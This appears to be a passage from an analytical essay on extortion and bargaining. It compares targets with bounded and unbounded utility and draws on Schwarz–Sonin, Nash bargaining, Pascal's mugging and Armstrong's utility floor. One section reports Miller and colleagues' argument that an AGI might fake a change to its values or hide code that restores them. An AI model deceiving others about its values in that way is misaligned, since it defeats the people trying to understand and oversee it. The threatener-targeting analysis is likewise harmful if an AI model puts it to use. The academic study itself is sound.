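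Their historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. D'Eon demanded money and permission to stay in England. The French court found the demand ridiculous, because publishing the letters would have made him a traitor in both countries. He then published a pamphlet containing small extracts and vague hints. Each hint did a little damage and might have led the English to steal the rest. France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

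Schwarz and Sonin treat small, certain harms and small chances of disaster as alternative ways to make a threat divisible. The two are equivalent for the risk-neutral parties in their model but very different for a satiable target. Destroying 10 of its 100 units for certain would reduce its utility by 0.008 percent, and it would give up at most 10 units to prevent this. A one-in-ten chance of losing all 100 has the same expected loss of resources, but the target would give up as many as 77 units to avoid it. D'Eon's method of leaking a little at a time would therefore work poorly against a satiable victim if the early leaks harmed only its surplus.

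Combining their mechanism with the credibility formula shows how little a threatener could expect to lose by coercing such a target. If the threatener loses 5 units by carrying out the threat, a risk large enough to get 10 units from a linear target gives it an expected loss of half a unit. The risk needed against the satiable target gives it an expected loss of about 0.0004 units, nearly 1,300 times less.

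This advantage shrinks if the threatener can repeat the risky action indefinitely. Schwarz and Sonin prove that an aggressor may then be able to extract almost everything that a risk-neutral victim would lose in a war. A one-in-ten risk repeated 44 times has a 99 percent chance of causing a war, and a nearly certain threat is about equally effective against any target. Curvature therefore matters most when the threatener can take only a few risks or only small ones. But their mechanism requires repetition with no fixed end. An aggressor that can strike only a fixed number of times has no future income to protect on the last occasion, so its threat is not credible then or, by backward induction, on any earlier occasion. The model also has an equilibrium in which the victim concedes nothing, so it shows what brinkmanship could achieve but does not predict that it will succeed.

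### When a risk-averse target would rather fight

Schwarz and Sonin prove their brinkmanship result only for risk-neutral parties. Their findings on risk-averse parties come from a different part of the paper, in which the aggressor would gain from a war. These findings partly count against the view that risk-averse targets are easy to coerce. The two sides can always agree on a tribute that keeps the peace if payments do not strengthen the aggressor. If payments do strengthen it, risk-neutral parties can still reach an agreement, but risk-averse parties may not.

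In their example, both sides have the utility function −e^(−c), where c is income measured from its level before any tribute. This curve has the same shape as the satiable one, but without a floor. A war would raise the aggressor's income by 2 and reduce the victim's by more than that. Each unit of tribute also adds one unit to what the aggressor would have after a war. To prevent an attack, the victim has to raise the tribute by about 0.64 units every period, forever. The victim discounts the future by 10 percent a period, but the utility it loses by paying grows much faster than that, so it does better to fight at once.

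Schwarz and Sonin suggest that similar reasoning may explain why Louis XVI and Nicholas II refused to share power before the French and Russian revolutions, since any concession would have helped their opponents demand another. A satiable target will readily give up its surplus, but it has a strong reason to resist early if it expects the demands to continue until they reach its core.

### What the threatener has to know, reach and want

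A threatener that does not know what is in the target's core may threaten the wrong thing. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on the conditions for extortion, notes that agents who hide or misrepresent their values weaken threats against them, because the threatener cannot find the most effective one. A satiable target gains a lot from such secrecy because it places little value on most of what it owns, so threats against most of its possessions would give little leverage.

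A threatener who can damage only the surplus, and not the core, may get nothing from a satiable target. By the formula alone, the satiable target would give up as many as 28 units to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 from its surplus, while the linear target would give up at most 5. The satiable target would give up more because it cares as little about those units as about most of the ones it saves. But very little of its utility is at stake, so a minor reason to refuse can outweigh the threat. Suppose that giving in lowers the target's utility by 1 percent through damaged reputation or pride. The threat to 50 units lowers its utility by only 0.07 percent on average, so it refuses to give up anything. If the threat were to all 100 units, it would still give up as many as 76. It would also ignore any threat with a credibility below 1 percent, which rules out the least credible threats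 in the table.

Satiable targets also have good reason to keep their core out of a threatener's reach. Foncel and Treich model a conflict in which two sides divide their resources between production and arms, and the loser gets nothing. When both sides' remaining resources affect the prize in the same way, the side with more fear of ruin spends more on arms and is more likely to win. A target that would surrender 77 units to a one-in-ten threat should be willing to spend nearly as much to remove the danger another way.

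The threatener must also want what the target can give. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* imagines that Alice has a button that would cancel Bob's PhD and erase his memory of it. If Bob has nothing else, she cannot extort him, because he cannot transfer the degree to her. Even a transferable surplus attracts only a threatener that values large quantities of resources. A satiable threatener would stop at about 20 units, so these targets have most to fear from linear threateners, which also make the largest demands. A linear threatener might find it easier to trade, however. The satiable target would sell 50 units of its surplus for anything that raised its utility by more than 0.7 percent, and it would have no reason to hide its core or arm itself against a buyer.

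The weakest premise is that the surplus is worth almost nothing to the target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that extremely rich people may turn to whichever of their preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, so someone whose ordinary needs are met might still value additional wealth almost linearly. Suppose 90 percent of the target's utility follows the satiable curve and the other 10 percent rises linearly with its holdings. A threat of ruin that is 10 percent credible would still extract up to 67 units. But to extract 10 units, the threat would have to be 1 percent credible instead of 0.008 percent, because the target now values those units more.

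## The case that targets with unbounded values face the larger threats

A satiable target's losses are limited when a threatener can only destroy what the target owns. But a threatener may also be able to create things the target hates, such as suffering, and the amount it could create does not depend on how much the target owns. People who hold the third view think this makes unbounded values more dangerous than bounded ones. If nothing limits how bad an outcome can be for the target, a threatener can keep making the threat larger until the target gives up everything. With a limit, larger threats eventually have no more effect than smaller ones.

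### Harm beyond what the target owns

Suppose a target has 100 units of resources. If it refuses to pay, there is a 10 percent chance that the threatener creates H units of harm, leaving the target's resources untouched. The linear target considers each unit of harm to be as bad as losing one unit of resources, so it will pay up to the expected harm, H/10. That is 1 unit when H is 10, 30 when H is 300, and all 100 when H is 1,000.

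For the satiable target, let H units of harm reduce utility by 1 − e^(−H/10). This loss never exceeds 1, so no amount of harm is worse for the target than losing everything it owns. The most it will pay is the c at which the utility it gives up equals the utility it expects to lose by refusing:

e^(−(100 − c)/10) − e^(−10) = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−H/10)).

The satiable target gives up about 72 units when H is 10 and 77 when H is 300, and the amount hardly rises after that. Small threats therefore extract much more from the satiable target than from the linear one, but the linear target gives up more once H is above roughly 770.

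These two targets value both resources and harm differently. To separate the two effects, the table also includes a target that values resources linearly but has the same cap on harm as the satiable one. It also includes a satiable target without a floor, whose curve continues below zero, so H units of harm reduce its utility by e^(H/10) − 1.

| Target | H = 10 | H = 300 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
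| Linear, no floor | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| Linear in resources, harm capped | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Satiable, harm capped | 72 | 77 | 77 |
| Satiable, no floor | 82 | 100 | 100 |

When a target has nearly reached its utility ceiling, it loses little utility by giving up its surplus, so even a small threat can extract most of it. A floor limits how much more a threatener can get by making the threat worse. The target that is linear in resources but has capped harm never gives up more than 10 units, even though its utility has no ceiling. The ordinary linear target is exposed to very large threats because its utility has no floor.

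The satiable target without a floor fares worst because it has both weaknesses. It gives up everything once H reaches about 24. When H is 300, the harm is about ten trillion times as bad for it as losing all its resources, so the threatener could take everything even if the threat had only about a one in ten trillion chance of being real.

A floor helps only if it is high enough. In the table, the worst possible harm is as bad as losing all 100 units. If it were ten times as bad, a threat with 10 percent credibility could take everything from either capped target. In general, if the worst harm is M times as bad as losing everything, a threat needs a credibility of 1/M to take everything.

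A larger threat also gets the threatener more if the two sides bargain. Suppose both have linear utility functions, and the threatener is certain to carry out its threat if refused but would lose 5 units by doing so. Nash's bargaining solution then gives the threatener (H − 5)/2, where H is the harm it threatens. It could get 47.5 units by threatening to destroy the target's 100 units, and all 100 by threatening 205 units of harm.

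### How large a threat can get

The size of a threat depends on how many resources the threatener can spend on harm and how much harm each unit creates. A threatener that can spend 20 units, each creating 15 units of harm, can threaten 300 units of harm. If its budget doubles, the most the linear target will give up doubles from 30 to 60, while the satiable target with capped harm still gives up about 77. Threateners therefore have a reason to commit more resources against targets without a floor, which is the main argument for the third view.

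The result depends on whether the target's resources grow along with the threatener's. If the linear target had 1,000 units and faced 3,000 units of harm, it would pay up to 300, the same 30 percent of its holdings as before. The satiable target with capped harm would pay up to 977. Linear targets lose a larger share only if threateners' resources grow faster than their own or if harm comes to take fewer resources to create.

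In a footnote in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) suggests that a threatener generally gets more leverage from the same resources by threatening to cause a specific harm than by threatening to destroy or refuse to produce an equal amount of good.

People find enormous threats harder to believe, which can protect the linear target from exaggeration. If it thinks that a threat of 100 units of harm is 10 percent credible and a threat of 1,000 units only 1 percent credible, it will give up at most 10 units in either case, so the threatener gains nothing by exaggerating. The same disbelief does not protect the satiable target without a floor, because every additional 10 units of harm multiplies its loss by about 2.7, and its belief in the threat would have to shrink just as fast.

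A mathematical result suggests that an agent's probabilities cannot always shrink fast enough to offset growing utilities. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, De Blanc (2007) considered an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could describe. He constructed a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities can shrink. The utilities are tied to the largest number that any of the first x programs outputs from a given input, which eventually outgrows every computable function of x. The agent's expected utility therefore converges only if its utility function is bounded. Because this problem arises whether or not anyone makes a threat, it gives a reason to doubt that such an agent could compare its options at all, but it does not imply that the agent would give in to a threat.

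Philosophers call the practical version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", a name Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 2007. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes it as a kind of blackmail. The victim is an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. A stranger tells it that he controls an infinite universe and will wipe out paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. The AI would hand over the resources even if it thought the chance that he was telling the truth was only one in a trillion.

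The mugger can also use a promise. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and claims to have magical powers. Pascal values happy days linearly and without limit, and his wallet is worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do as he says. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet. The expected value of this promise is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

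A ceiling would have helped Pascal, but a floor would not, because he accepted a promise and faced no threat. For a 10 percent chance of receiving another 1,000 units, the linear target would give up as many as all 100 of its own. The satiable target would give up only about 1 unit for the same chance, however much the mugger promised, because it is already close to its ceiling.

### Putting a floor under a utility function

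If the missing floor is the problem, the designers of an AI system could add one. *Change utility, reduce extortion* (Armstrong, 2017) proposes this for a "friendly" AI (one that pursues goals that are good for people) with an unbounded utility function. Armstrong would find a level of utility so low that the world would almost certainly never fall below it unless another AI was deliberately making things worse. The friendly AI would then treat every outcome below that level as equally bad. A threatener would gain nothing by threatening to push utility below that level, and would do less damage if it carried out its threat.

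Suppose the linear target's utility has a floor of −1. Its utility is 1 when it holds 100 units and faces no harm, so its utility can fall by at most 2. A 10 percent threat can extract no more than 20 units, and any harm beyond 200 units adds nothing. With a floor of −10, however, a 10 percent threat of 1,000 units of harm would still extract all 100 units.

Armstrong's floor would have to be very low, since ordinary disasters must stay above it. In the discussion of his proposal, even human extinction counts as above the floor. The proposal would therefore do little against ordinary extortion and is mainly useful against extreme threats like those in Pascal's mugging. Choosing the level is also difficult, because it requires estimating how likely extremely bad outcomes are to happen by accident. If the estimate is wrong, the AI will be indifferent between disasters it ought to distinguish.

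Armstrong also suggests a version that still ranks outcomes below the floor correctly. It changes the curve so that a threatener would aim for the floor and have no reason to go lower. This makes the AI's preferences strange around that point, but he expects the AI to stay away from it. He calls these methods crude hacks and does not claim that they solve extortion.

One commenter objects that a floor on the AI's utility would not block every such threat. If the utility has no ceiling, a threatener could threaten to cap how much good the AI can ever achieve, and losing an unlimited reward could be as bad for the AI as suffering an unlimited punishment. The commenter suggests adding a ceiling too. The reply was that we would like the AI to achieve unlimited good, and a ceiling would almost guarantee that it does not.

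The commenter then points out that a threatener could let the AI reach a very high level of utility and only then threaten to take it away. Even with a floor on utility, the fall could be as large as the threatener liked. An AI that expected this might stop its own progress just below the level that would prompt the threat. Another participant agrees that the AI should wait until it can protect its gains, but sees no need for it to change its values. In either case, the AI gives up or delays improvements because of a threat that no one has made yet.

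### Agents that change what they want

Miller and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad, human-like abilities, could also benefit from changing its own utility function when it deals with other powerful agents. For example, it could make giving in to blackmail extremely unpleasant for itself. If potential blackmailers knew that it would never give in, even when it believed their threats, they would probably leave it alone.

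Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI can benefit from changing its values because other agents respond to those values as well as to its behavior. If refusing to pay is the best policy by its current values, the AGI could refuse without changing them, but a blackmailer who can see that it would prefer to pay when the time comes will still make the threat. The AGI therefore benefits from the change only if it cares how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function. An AGI much more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its values.

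The change also has to be believable. An AGI would best serve its original values by convincing others that it had changed when it hadn't, and the others know this. It might also change sincerely but hide a program that later restores its old values. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and they expect AGIs to choose utility functions that others can easily check.

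It is also hard to specify what the AGI should refuse. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must divide $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. An agent that could not bear to receive less than $80 would probably get $80, which looks much like blackmail, but if both agents insisted on $80, both would get nothing. An agent that asks for $50, however, is reasonable, as is a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 coffee until the customer pays. An AGI that refused too broadly would lose useful deals, such as paying an enemy to become an ally.

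The AGI could protect itself from Pascal's mugging by no longer caring about the very unlikely disasters that muggers exploit, or by starting to enjoy taking revenge on anyone who tries it. The first change has a similar effect to Armstrong's floor, except that the AGI ignores outcomes that are too unlikely rather than too bad. It also has a similar drawback, because some unlikely disasters are real risks.

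An AGI could even profit from its enemies. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet hostile agents, so it changes its utility function to make only green paperclips terrible for it. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, proposes a similar change as a general defense. The agent adds a "meaningless" goal to its utility function so that threateners target this goal instead of its original ones. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the agent cares about the new goal exactly as much as the old one and responds to threats against either in the same way. A linear target would still give up as much as 30 units to avoid a 10 percent chance of 300 units of harm. Baumann accepts that the method does not prevent the loss of resources.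 It helps when the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, because the harm then falls on something that did not originally matter.

### Moral views and carried-out threats

Carried-out threats could do enormous damage in a far future where groups with different moral views control vast resources. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that they could cost the future much of its value or leave it worse than nothing. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought considers on which moral views the future could still be mostly great if carried-out threats used up a small but meaningful fraction of all resources. A mostly great future is one at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

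The answer depends partly on how a view with a ceiling combines good and bad things. In what MacAskill and Moorhouse call joint aggregation, the view subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling to the result. In what they call separate aggregation, it applies one curve to all the good things and another to all the bad things, then adds the results.

| Moral view | Prospect of a mostly great future |
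|---|---|
| Ceiling, joint aggregation, bads not much weightier than goods | Likely |
| Ceiling, joint aggregation, bads much weightier | Unlikely |
| Ceiling, separate aggregation | Unlikely |
| No ceiling, bads not much weightier | Uncertain |
| No ceiling, bads much weightier | Unlikely |

The satiable curve illustrates the difference. Suppose a future has 1,000 units of resources, and carried-out threats turn 10 of them into harm while the other 990 do good. With joint aggregation, the net good is 980 units, and the future's value is almost exactly at the ceiling of 1. With separate aggregation and harm capped at 1, the good is worth almost 1 but the harm subtracts 0.63, leaving about 0.37. Without that cap, the harm subtracts 1.72, leaving about -0.72, which is worse than nothing.

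Separate aggregation is very sensitive to harm because extra good cannot make up for harm once the good is near its ceiling. In an example from MacAskill's series, a civilization spreads across 10²² stars, and only one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. If a single good solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling, a single bad one is enough to get more than halfway to the floor, and the future is no longer mostly great.

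A linear view that weighs good and bad equally does much better, losing only 2 percent of the possible value in the 1,000-unit future because the 10 units do harm instead of good. A calculation in MacAskill's series agrees, and also finds that the future would be worse than nothing if bad things counted 100 times as much as good ones. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that they should count about 4 to 10 times as much, which would make the loss 5 to 11 percent.

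The linear view's prospects are uncertain for a different reason. On this view, a mostly great future requires most of the universe's resources to go towards whatever is most valuable, and other groups with linear values want those resources for something else. Forethought thinks that if value-destroying threats could be prevented, the future would be mostly great on all views except linear ones.

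These findings count against the simplest form of the third view. When threats use a fixed share of all resources, having no upper limit on value protects a moral view, because the good can keep growing along with the harm. The views in the most danger limit how good an outcome can be but have a much larger limit, or none, on how bad it can be. In an example from MacAskill's series, the best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction 0. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the unbounded view but −10,000 on a view that is bounded only above. If the alternative to extinction were a gamble between the best and worst futures, extinction would be better on the unbounded view only if the chance of the worst future were above one in two. On the view bounded only above, a chance of about one in 10,000 would be enough.

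MacAskill and Moorhouse find floors implausible for moral views, whether those views aggregate goods and bads separately or jointly. With separate aggregation, they object that a view with a floor could favor adding suffering for the sake of a few good things. With joint aggregation, a view near its floor could approve of a coin toss between vast additional suffering and just enough good to make up for the suffering that already exists. A floor that makes sense as protection against extortion may therefore misrepresent what the agent ought to care about.

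Joint aggregation, the one kind of view likely to survive carried-out threats, also has an odd implication. If a future contained a million galaxies of terrible things and just enough good things to balance them, adding one pleasant solar system could make it mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much.

Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that means sacrificing a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether a legal system could prevent them reliably and still be acceptable to everyone. They say they have not looked into threats deeply and that little public writing on the subject exists, partly because learning about it can make threats more likely.

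### Great wealth and linear preferences

How much threats to linear targets matter depends on how many targets will have linear values. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such values to become more common as people get richer and turn to the preferences that take longest to satisfy.

The earlier target's utility is nine-tenths satiable and one-tenth linear, 0.9 × (1 − e^(−x/10)) + 0.1 × x/100. An additional unit adds more utility through the satiable part up to about 45 units, and through the linear part after that. The linear part supplies only a tenth of the target's utility at 100 units, but more than half at 1,000 and 92 percent at 10,000. At these larger amounts, the target behaves almost like a linear agent when it decides whether to give up another unit, even though its values have not changed.

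These linear preferences need not be altruistic. Forethought suggests that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more shrines to themselves. Wealth has not made today's billionaires especially generous. They give away about $50 billion a year, while their wealth of about $16 trillion would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could lead more people to adopt linear values.

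This argument concerns how people value additional goods, so it does not show that their aversion to harm is unbounded. But it does make the timing of any bargain matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider people with quasilinear utility, which is linear in one good and has diminishing returns in the others. If these people bargained now under Nash's solution, they might get most of what they want from the goods with diminishing returns. Once they were very rich, they would already have enough of those goods and would be much harder to satisfy.

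## Whether a concession is counted in resources or in value lost

A target can give up most of its resources and lose little of what it values. Suppose again that a linear threatener with 5 units can use them up to destroy all 100 of the target's units, and both sides are certain it will do so if the target refuses. Under Nash's solution, a satiable target gives up more units than a linear one but loses a much smaller share of its utility. Which target does worse therefore depends on whether the concession is counted in units or in utility.

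### Three settlements for one threat

At Nash's solution, both sides would accept the same risk of a breakdown for one more unit. If the target keeps y units, the threatener ends 105 − y units better off than after a breakdown, and the condition becomes

u(y)/u′(y) = 105 − y.

The left side is the target's fear of ruin. Kurz and Aumann (1977) introduced this coefficient in *Power and Taxes*, and Foncel and Treich credit them with noticing that Nash's solution makes it equal for the two sides. Their model of taxation resembles extortion. The economist Osborne explains that the majority in it can take everything a minority owns, and the minority can destroy its own property first. Neither happens in equilibrium, but the two threats determine the tax.

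For the satiable target, the equation becomes 10(e^(y/10) − 1) = 105 − y. If the target keeps 20 units, the left side is about 64 and the right side is 85, so it can still hold out for more. If it keeps 25, the left side is about 112 and the right side is 80, so it has kept too much. The two sides are equal, at about 82.7, when it keeps about 22.3 units. The target therefore hands over about 77.7 units, and its utility falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.892.

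| Target | Units handed over | Share of utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47.5 | 47.5% |
| Square root | 65 | 41% |
| Satiable | 78 | 11% |

The contrast grows with wealth. If the satiable target owned 1,000 units and the threatener would still lose 5 by destroying them, the target would hand over about 954 and lose only 1 percent of its utility. A linear target with the same wealth would hand over 497.5 and lose almost half of its utility.

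No target in this situation can lose more than half its utility at Nash's solution. If we rescale both utilities so that each side gains 1 from the settlement, Nash's proof shows that no agreement gives them a combined gain of more than 2. Keeping everything is one possible agreement, so it is worth at most 2 to the target, and the target's gain of 1 from the settlement is at least half of that. The share of its units that the target hands over has no similar limit.

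### The same share at the limit

The targets also differ in the most they would pay, but here the difference in utility disappears. If q is the chance that refusal leads to total loss, we can rearrange the formula for the largest acceptable concession c as

u(100) − u(100 − c) = q × [u(100) − u(0)].

The left side is the utility the target loses by conceding, and the bracket is the utility at risk. Every target therefore loses the same share, q, of the utility at risk, whatever the curvature of its utility function. To avoid a 10 percent threat, for example, each target will give up 10 percent of its utility, whether that takes 10 units of resources or 77.

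When the threat covers only part of the target's holdings, the concession can be a much smaller share of its total utility. Faced with an even chance of losing 50 units, the linear, square-root and satiable targets will give up at most 25, 27 and 43 units respectively. At that maximum, each target loses half the utility at risk, which is 25 percent of total utility for the linear target, 15 percent for the square-root target and 0.3 percent for the satiable target.

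The same calculation applies to threats to create harm, unless the target runs out of units before reaching the most it would be willing to give up. A target with linear utility and 100 units, facing a 10 percent chance of 300 units of harm, will give up as many as 30 units. That is 10 percent of the utility at risk, but 30 percent of the utility it gets from its resources. The equal-share result is consistent with the view that targets with unbounded utility face larger threats, because that view concerns how much utility can be at risk.

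The result follows almost directly from how economists construct utility. A payment reduces a target's utility by 10 percent of the amount at risk exactly when the target is indifferent between paying and taking a 10 percent chance of the threatened loss. The equal shares are therefore not evidence that the three targets would suffer equally.

Units are no better as a measure of suffering. Foncel and Treich also define a compensating premium, the smallest sum an agent would accept to face a chance of ruin. For a 10 percent chance, the linear target would need about 11 units and the square-root target about 23. No sum would be enough for the satiable target, because a 90 percent chance of reaching its ceiling is worth less to it than the 100 units it already has. Yet it would give up at most 77 units to avoid the same risk, so the risk's size in units depends on whether we measure what the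 target would give up to avoid it or what would compensate the target for facing it.

### Who needs which measure

The threatener and anyone it might threaten next want to know how many units it will get. Schwarz and Sonin study transfers that shift the balance of power between aggressor and victim, but such transfers can also endanger third parties. In the example, the threatener has 52.5 units after settling with the linear target and almost 83 after settling with the satiable one. If destroying 100 units always takes 5 units, it could then threaten to destroy 1,050 units in the first case and about 1,650 in the second.

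The target and those who share its values care about the utility lost. To them, handing over the 78 units could be reasonable, since the satiable target keeps 89 percent of what it values. Its neighbors might beg it to refuse, because the concession puts them in danger. The less a target values its surplus, the less its own interests reflect that danger.

The two measures are harder to separate if the target cares about the threatener's wealth. Forethought mentions people who might want more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. Suppose a target with 100 units cares only about its lead over the threatener, initially 95 units. Each unit it hands over reduces the lead by two, while carrying out the threat would leave both sides with nothing and reduce the lead to zero. The target would refuse any demand above 47.5 units even if it were certain that the threat would be carried out,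 whereas the other targets would hand over up to 100.

### Whom a threatener would choose

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener with several possible targets will pick the one it judges most vulnerable. If the threatener wants resources, that judgment depends on how much each target owns as well as the share it will give up. The table shows how many units the other targets would have to own to give up as much as a satiable target with 100 units. The first three rows use the largest concession a target would accept when it could lose everything, and the last uses Nash's solution for a certain threat that costs 5 units to carry out.

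| Threat | Satiable target with 100 units pays | Linear target would need | Square-root target would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance | 54 | 5,400 | 2,700 |
| 10% chance | 77 | 770 | 405 |
| 50% chance | 93 | 186 | 124 |
| Certain, with bargaining | 78 | 160 | 119 |

A threatener that few people believe should therefore look for satiable targets, even much poorer ones, while one that everyone believes should pay more attention to wealth. If a widely believed threatener can also make a single final demand, it can take nearly everything from any target, so it should choose the richest.

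The satiable targets in the table have a large surplus. Some satiable targets will not, because easily satisfied values need few resources and give their holders little reason to accumulate more. A satiable target with only its core of 20 units would give up at most about 5 units to avoid a 10 percent chance of ruin, the same as a linear target with 50 units. Such a target may be safe only because a threatener would gain too little to justify the effort.

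Dividing the surplus among several owners could have a similar effect. *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves open whether a victim could protect itself by splitting into several agents, because a threatener might extort them one at a time. Curvature gives satiable agents another reason to split. If each faced a 10 percent chance of ruin, five satiable agents with 20 units each would give up at most 25 units in total, compared with 77 for one agent that owned all 100. For linear agents the total is 10 either way. Splitting works because it turns one agent's surplus into other agents' cores, so it fails if the five agents pool their holdings or care only about their combined total.

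Shared values also affect which target a threatener chooses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a threatener may avoid harming something powerful agents care about, because those agents could retaliate. A payment uses only the target's resources, but carrying out a threat against a shared value harms everyone who holds that value. A satiable target with powerful allies who share its values may therefore be a worse choice than its willingness to pay suggests.

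The threatener also has to guess the shape of its victim's utility function, which is usually harder to observe than wealth. Ellsberg calls successful blackmail an art partly because payoffs and risks are subjective and a threatener can only estimate them. Suppose a threatener makes a 10 percent threat, would lose 5 units by carrying it out, and does not know whether a target with 100 units is linear or satiable. Either type of target would give up 10 units, but only a satiable one would give up 77. Demanding 77 brings in more on average if the chance that the target is satiable is above about 14 percent. A few satiable targets in a population could therefore lead threateners to make demands that linear targets will refuse, and some of those refusals would end in punishment.

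### Comparing utility between agents

The table of settlements lists a 47.5 percent loss and an 11 percent loss, but it is not obvious that they can be compared. Many economists have thought such comparisons impossible. Narens and Luce (1983) trace the usual arguments for this view to principles like those of the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought nobody could measure another person's feelings. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham's complaint that adding different people's happiness is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears.

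In technical terms, the objection is that the unit of each utility scale is a convention. Multiplying the satiable target's utility by 1,000 leaves its preferences unchanged but raises its loss at the settlement from 0.108 to 108. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that a bargaining rule that adds up utilities would let people change the outcome by declaring a different scale.

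The number of units each target hands over stays the same, because Nash's solution does not depend on the scale of either side's utility. *Thirteen ways to split a cake* quotes the same point from a standard textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green: Nash's solution uses more than the order of each person's preferences but does not require comparing one person's utility with another's.

Bargainers can decide who should give way without a common scale. In a theory by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, the side less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. Suppose the target offers 40 units and the threatener demands 90. The threatener would accept up to a 53 percent chance of breakdown to get its demand rather than take the offer. If the target is linear, it would accept up to 83 percent to get its own terms, so the threatener gives way. If it is satiable, it would accept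 only 37 percent, so the target gives way. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, notes that John Harsanyi restated this theory in modern utility terms and showed that it leads to Nash's solution.

The percentages of utility lost also stay the same when a target's utility function is rescaled, because each is a ratio of two differences on that target's own scale. Each percentage is the highest chance of losing everything that the target would accept to avoid the concession. The linear target would accept up to a 47.5 percent chance to avoid handing over 47.5 units, while the satiable target would accept only up to an 11 percent chance to avoid handing over 78. An observer could in principle learn both numbers by offering the targets gambles.

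*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* contains measures of both kinds. One is the target's loss from paying divided by the additional loss it would suffer if the threatener punished it. At the three settlements this ratio is about 0.90, 0.69 and 0.12, whatever scale we use. Another is the harm to the target divided by the threatener's own loss, and the essay suggests that extortion works well only if this ratio is above 1. In its example, pressing Alice's button costs her $500 and Bob $10,000, so the ratio is 20. If we measure Alice's utility in cents and Bob's in dollars, it falls to 0.2, although the threat hasn't changed. Measuring both losses in dollars avoids the problem, but then we are comparing money, not utility.

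We can't conclude from the percentages alone that the linear target suffers more, because that would require assuming that losing everything is equally bad for both targets. Relative utilitarianism makes a similar assumption by rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding it up. If losing everything were more than about 4.4 times as bad for the satiable target as for the linear one, the satiable target's 11 percent loss would be worse than the linear target's 47.5 percent loss. Preferences over gambles aren't enough to determine whether this is so, so we need a moral judgment or other evidence about the two targets' welfare.

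The view that unbounded targets face larger threats is only partly right. We can say that a threat is ten times as bad for a target as losing everything it owns, because both losses are on that target's scale. But we need a common scale to say that an unbounded target has more to lose than a bounded one, because a utility function that never goes below −1 might belong to an agent whose worst outcome matters enormously.

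## Whether the results hold under other bargaining models and in the laboratory

Under Nash's bargaining solution, a linear threatener that can destroy everything a target owns gets 47.5 units from a linear target, 65 from a square-root target and 78 from a satiable one. These figures illustrate the theorem that a more risk-averse bargainer gets less. The theorem assumes that an agreement's terms are certain, that each side knows the other's preferences, and that the more risk-averse bargainer dislikes every gamble more. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions and found cases in which the theorem fails.

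### Payments that may not buy safety

Roth and Rothblum explain their exception by arguing that a more risk-averse player needs better terms, as compensation, to accept an agreement that might leave that player worse off than no deal.

Ransoms can work out this way. A family that pays and never gets the hostage back is worse off than if it had refused. Suppose a threatener will certainly destroy 50 of a target's 100 units if it refuses to pay, and there is a chance r that the target loses those units even if it pays. The most the target will pay is the c that solves

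(1 − r)·u(100 − c) + r·u(50 − c) = u(50).

When r is 20 percent, the linear target will pay up to 40 units, the square-root target 37 and the satiable target only 16. Refusing is now the safe choice and paying is the gamble, so Jensen's inequality works in the opposite direction from before. For a concave target, the average utility from paying is at most the utility of the average holding, 100 − c − 50r. The target will therefore pay only if that average is at least 50 units, so it never pays more than 50(1 − r), the linear target's limit.

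Nash's solution shows the same reversal. The table assumes a linear threatener that uses up 5 units whenever it destroys the 50.

| Chance of losing the 50 units after paying | Linear target pays | Square-root target pays | Satiable target pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5 | 24 | 34 |
| 20% | 18 | 17.6 | 8 |

A chance of about 2.4 percent is enough to bring the satiable target's payment below the linear target's. The satiable target would hardly notice losing either 50 units or 40, but losing both would leave it with only 10.

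The exception does not apply when the threatener can threaten everything the target owns, because no agreement can leave the target worse off than refusing would. A threatener that can threaten only part of what a satiable target owns needs a reputation for keeping its word.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

In many standoffs, neither side makes formal offers, and each waits for the other to give in. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies a standoff in which neither side knows how risk-averse the other is. Two people can produce a steady flow of output for a fixed period, but only once they agree how to share it. Each demands the same share, more than half, and chooses only when to accept the other's demand. Players all rank sure outcomes in the same way and differ only in their attitudes to gambles.

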